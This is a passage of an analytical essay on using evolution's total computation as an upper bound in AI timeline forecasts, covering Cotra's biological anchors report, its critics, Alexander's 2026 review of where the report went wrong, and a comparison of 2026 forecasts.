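Erdil also suggested that we might not need a correction. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain, hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart on average, so the last one would have been about 300 million years ago. If everything that matters for general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, it came after the last hard step and didn't require luck. They agree that anyone who accepts both Hanson's model and the recent date can ignore the problem.

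This doesn't follow. The model gives the average gap between consecutive hard steps, and between the last hard step and the end of the window, about a billion years from now. It doesn't give the time between the last hard step and the present. If the remaining steps were easy, people would have appeared soon after the last hard one, so we should not be surprised if that step was recent. It might even have been the origin of human intelligence.

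A better argument for Erdil's conclusion is that the change from ape to person was too quick to be a hard step. If the change became possible only 10 million years ago, and there were six hard steps in all, the chance of its happening so quickly is about 1%. But that figure depends on when the change became possible. Perhaps it could have happened in any fairly clever animal, and birds and mammals went tens of millions of years without it. If it became possible 60 million years ago, the chance is 6%, and if it became possible with the first nervous systems, the chance is about 50%. The recent date is therefore evidence against a hard last step, and fairly strong evidence if only apes could have taken it, but nobody knows which animals could have.

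We can estimate how much computation an engineer would need to reproduce such a step. If six equally hard steps together have a chance of one in 10^20, each takes about 4 trillion years on average. Simulating all of Cotra's animals for that long would take about 10^45 FLOP. An engineer who had already evolved something like an ape, and who simulated only a population of 10 million of them, would need about 10^42 FLOP. That is ten times Cotra's total, a difference well within the uncertainty of her estimate. But the engineer would have to know to choose apes, and the step could take up to 10^17 times as long if it accounted for most of the improbability.

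## From an upper bound to a date

To turn a total such as 10^41 FLOP into a date, a forecaster has to predict how much computation AI developers will be able to use in each future year. The best-known attempt is Cotra's 2020 report, which is also the source of the 10^41 figure. She wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety.

### How the report reaches 2052

Cotra first estimated a probability distribution for how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She combined the ranges from each anchor, weighting them by how plausible she found the anchor, with 10% for evolution and 65% for training a brain-sized network. She split the 65% by how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance, with 20% for seconds or minutes, 30% for hours or days, and 15% for months or years.

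She then gave no probability to amounts below about 10^23 FLOP, which is what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft. She also lowered the probability of amounts up to 10^27 FLOP, reasoning that if so little were enough, some company would probably have paid for it already. Grok 4's training run falls within that range.

The other half of the calculation is supply:

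effective compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms since 2020

The last factor is needed because she stated the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a run of 10^30 FLOP can do what would have taken 10^31 FLOP in 2020. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, she assumed spending of $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until 2040, which gives about $180 billion. Spending would then grow more slowly until it reached 1% of GDP, and after that it would grow with the economy at 3% a year.

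The probability for a given year is the share of the first spread that lies below that year's effective compute. In *Biological Anchors*, an explanation of the report on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Other summaries differ by a few years. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute point out that these are probabilities that the necessary compute will be attainable, not that someone will have built the AI.

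### What the evolution anchor adds

Anchors that require less computation than evolution account for 80% of the probability in this mixture. Once developers have as much computation as evolution used, the probability can rise to 90%. It cannot go higher, because Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that even this amount is too little, and she gave that possibility no date.

The evolution anchor therefore has very little influence on the median, but it limits how late the forecast can run. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, calls the anchor "very conservative" in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his plain-language summary of the report, and says that even on its own it gives about a 50% chance by 2100. With a weight of 10%, it contributes about 5 percentage points to the forecast's 80% chance by that year.

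The size of the held-back 10% matters more. Cotra thought someone could defend 25%, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more. Her main reason was that training already beat evolution easily, since training AlphaStar took less computation than all the animals in her estimate perform in a second. She also thought engineers could use smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. Because nobody has experience with a training run of 10^41 FLOP, she doubted that even experts could be confident it would fail.

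These are good reasons to think engineers get more out of each operation than evolution did, but they don't address luck. If the step from ape to person succeeds on only one planet in a trillion, evolution's total is too small no matter how well AlphaStar plays. Cotra also assumed that engineers would have the environments they needed, which Lin and Sempere had questioned. Someone who takes these problems seriously might prefer a weight of 25%. Scaling down the other weights to match would lower the figure for 2100 from about 80% to 67% and move the median to the year for which Cotra's own forecast gives 60%.

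### Eighteen orders of magnitude at two speeds

The largest training runs of 2020 took roughly 10^23 FLOP, so evolution's total was 18 orders of magnitude away. At a constant rate of growth, the wait is:

years = 18 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 review of the forecast on Astral Codex Ten, gives two growth rates for effective compute. Cotra, and the researcher Tom Davidson in a later version of her model, expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while data from Epoch AI put the real figure at 10.7-fold. The wait is about 32 years at the first rate and 17 at the second. The table shows the wait for other increases in effective compute, including twelve orders of magnitude, Alexander's rough figure for the whole distance to human-level AI.

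| Effective compute needed | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^35 FLOP (twelve orders above 2020) | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^41 FLOP (Cotra's evolution total) | 2052 | 2037 |
| 10^45 FLOP (Erdil's total from sunlight) | 2060 | 2041 |
| 4 × 10^51 FLOP (top of Shulman and Bostrom's range) | 2071 | 2048 |

Even very large disagreements about evolution change the date by fairly few years. The largest total is about 40 billion times Cotra's, but it delays the date by 19 years at the slower rate and 10 at the faster one.

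The 2052 date in this table coincidentally matches Cotra's median. She expected growth to slow, so the evolution anchor on its own reaches even odds only around 2100.

Cotra was right not to extend the trend indefinitely. Epoch AI's 10.7-fold annual growth combines a 3.6-fold increase in computation with a 3.0-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency. (Computation alone has grown as fast as Cotra expected computation and algorithmic efficiency to grow combined.) If both trends continued until 2037, algorithms would be about 200 million times as efficient as in 2020, and the training run itself would take about 5 × 10^32 FLOP. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so at 40% of its peak speed it uses nearly 2 × 10^-12 joules per operation. On H100s, the run would use about as much energy as the world uses in a year and a half. Chips would have to become about 150 times as efficient for the run to use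 1% of the world's annual energy.

The slower trend is even harder to sustain for long enough, because less of its growth comes from better algorithms. The run in 2052 would take about 2 × 10^37 FLOP, which on H100s would use as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in nine years.

Money would also run short. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, so spending a trillion dollars on a training run would cover six of the 18 orders of magnitude. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would have to cover the other 12. Growth could also speed up for a while if AI systems did more of the research. When Davidson added that possibility to the model in 2023, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

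### Does it matter what biology used?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he makes his case through an imaginary conversation that begins in 1988 with Hans Moravec. In a book published that year, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and he expected human-level AI by about 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

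According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one with a given amount of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the first from a graph, but he knew almost nothing about the other two. Estimates of the total computation used by brains or evolution don't supply the missing information, because both use computation so differently from anything engineers will build.

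Some tasks may take a brain far more operations than a chip. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of operations at once. A fast chip can imitate 1,000 simultaneous operations by doing them one after another, but 1,000 slow processors can't in general speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts, and nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

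He gave even less weight to totals based on evolution. He said that in about 2006 he had dismissed one such total, 10^43 operations, as irrelevant because it appealed mainly to people who had no idea how to design a mind.

Most of these arguments imply that engineers will need less computation than biology did. That is a problem for using 10^41 as a best estimate, but not for using it as an upper limit. This was Karnofsky's main reply in his Cold Takes essay for sceptics, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. By the time developers can afford an extremely wasteful route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. Evolution's search can therefore set a limit for engineers' search even though the two are very different.

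Yudkowsky answered that a method sets an upper bound only if it would actually produce general AI. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3, trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's abilities. Language models have since become much more capable than that, but developers have also added a great deal of reinforcement learning to their training, so nobody has run exactly the experiment he described.

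His objection is strongest against the evolution anchor, for a reason he didn't emphasise. We know that evolution's search worked once, in a physical world that didn't have to be simulated. If a rerun would usually fail, having enough compute for one doesn't give us an upper bound. Otherwise, I agree with Karnofsky on the logic, but I agree with Yudkowsky that knowing 10^41 FLOP would be enough doesn't help anyone choose between 2030 and 2045.

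### Where the model was fragile

Marius Hobbhahn proposed cutting the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%, but this makes little difference to the forecast. If the other seven percentage points are shared proportionally among the anchors that require less compute, the chance by 2052 rises from 50% to about 54%. Astral Codex Ten quotes a more damaging criticism from Hobbhahn, that the model was overconfident because it used single values for how fast computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Cotra allowed for enormous uncertainty about how much compute is needed, but much less about how fast it would become available.

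*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes almost the opposite complaint. It questions whether her estimate should make anyone much less uncertain about the date, because her range for the required compute covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold annual growth, compute takes 36 years to increase by 20 orders of magnitude, which supports the complaint. At 10.7-fold annual growth, it takes 19 years.

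The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model rested mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the long-running trend of fitting more components on a chip, but people often use the name for the falling price of computing. If the price keeps falling for long enough, developers will be able to afford any amount of computing, even enough to simulate all of evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful because it calculates when the necessary compute will be available.

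Alexander's reply is convincing for the lower anchors, which developers might reach within a decade or two. It is weaker for evolution's total compute, because higher spending alone could close only a third of the gap. A forecaster who relies on that total is betting that chips will keep getting cheaper and algorithms better for decades.

Nostalgebraist also briefly made a criticism that turned out to be more important: Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers, and had said that she had researched this part of the model least.

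### What went wrong

In his 2026 review, Alexander concludes that Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of computing, but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about 200% more efficient each year.

Cotra relied on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown that measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a system that nobody has built. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction.

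A simple calculation supports Alexander's view that this one mistake caused most of the error. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the expected rate. Correcting only the figure for algorithms raises the rate to about 8.3-fold a year and cuts the time to 13 years. Correcting everything else as well shortens it by only one more year.

In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's version of the model with Epoch AI's data and found that the corrected model predicted AGI in 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but the match doesn't test the model, since current opinion could be wrong too. We can check the model's inputs against the past six years, but we can't yet check its assumption about how much compute is enough for AGI.

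The review also mistakenly gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's 10^41. The difference would delay the date by seven years at the slower rate of growth and four at the faster one. The error doesn't affect Alexander's argument, because he found that the anchors at the two extremes roughly cancel out, so the forecast barely changes if we keep only the brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days.

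### Cotra's view now

According to Alexander, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published on Planned Obsolescence in early 2026, she writes that the software engineering forecasts she had made on 14 January already seemed much too conservative.

By November she was considerably more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". As "naively" indicates, this is what follows from extending a trend, not a new median. Her evidence comes from measurements of AI systems and the companies that build them, not from biology.

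The most influential of these is a METR report published on 5 November, for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Its main finding, as Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

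Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version. OpenAI released more detailed data the following week. Mother Jones reports that, on a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. The companies may really differ, or the measure may be unreliable.

### What the models can and can't do

Today's models can do a great deal, although training them took about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution did. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that for software tasks this length was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second figure is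 very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of METR's hardest tasks.

Mother Jones describes the leading models as superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. It also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with Claude's help. Other mathematicians need to check such a major claim carefully.

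Success at well-defined problems doesn't show that a model can do a whole job. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are scored automatically, don't involve working with anyone else, and seldom have penalties for mistakes. Real work usually has messier goals. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the AI OpenAI and Google use internally completes much shorter tasks than METR's results suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the popular forecasts predicted.

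This is the best evidence against very short timelines, because it comes from the kind of work that matters most to those timelines. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

These models still fall short of human-level AI, but their progress is evidence that general abilities don't require anything close to the total computation evolution used, at least when a model can learn from human text.

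### How far the forecasts diverge

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than do without it. The project brought its dates forward again after METR's report. Mowshowitz describes that update in *Quickly, There's No Time* and thinks it goes slightly too far. Alexander gives a more spread-out forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

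| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report (2020) | Enough compute to train transformative AI | 50% by 2052 |
| Alexander (2026) | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Kokotajlo (April 2026) | Automated coder | median of mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher | median of 2027, previously about 2030 |
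| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the milestones. A system could outperform every AI researcher and still be unable to do most office jobs. The speed of the revisions is also a reason for caution, because if one partly redacted report can move a median by three years, another could move it back.

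### Who the bound still constrains

None of the 2026 forecasts in the table depends on evolution's total compute. Even at 10.7-fold growth, effective compute wouldn't reach 10^41 FLOP until about 2037, later than all of their medians. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2034 thinks that far less compute will be enough.

Developers have covered about a third of the distance to the upper bound, measured in orders of magnitude, and have twelve orders left. Grok 4's training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Algorithms improved 3.0-fold a year over five years, so the same training would have taken about 10^29 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020.

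The bound matters only to people who think human-level AI may come late. Alexander, for instance, gives a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045. If effective compute kept growing at its recent rate, developers would pass evolution's total in 2037. He therefore needs a reason to think that growth will slow or that evolution's total won't be enough. He gives one of each: a worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028, and the chance that he is fundamentally wrong about everything.

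A slowdown could postpone the bound by decades. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and only 1.3-fold a year after that, because spending has levelled off and the easy improvements to algorithms are gone. It would then reach 10^41 FLOP in the 2090s. A sceptic who expects such a slowdown can accept Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation and still doubt that anyone will build human-level AI this century.
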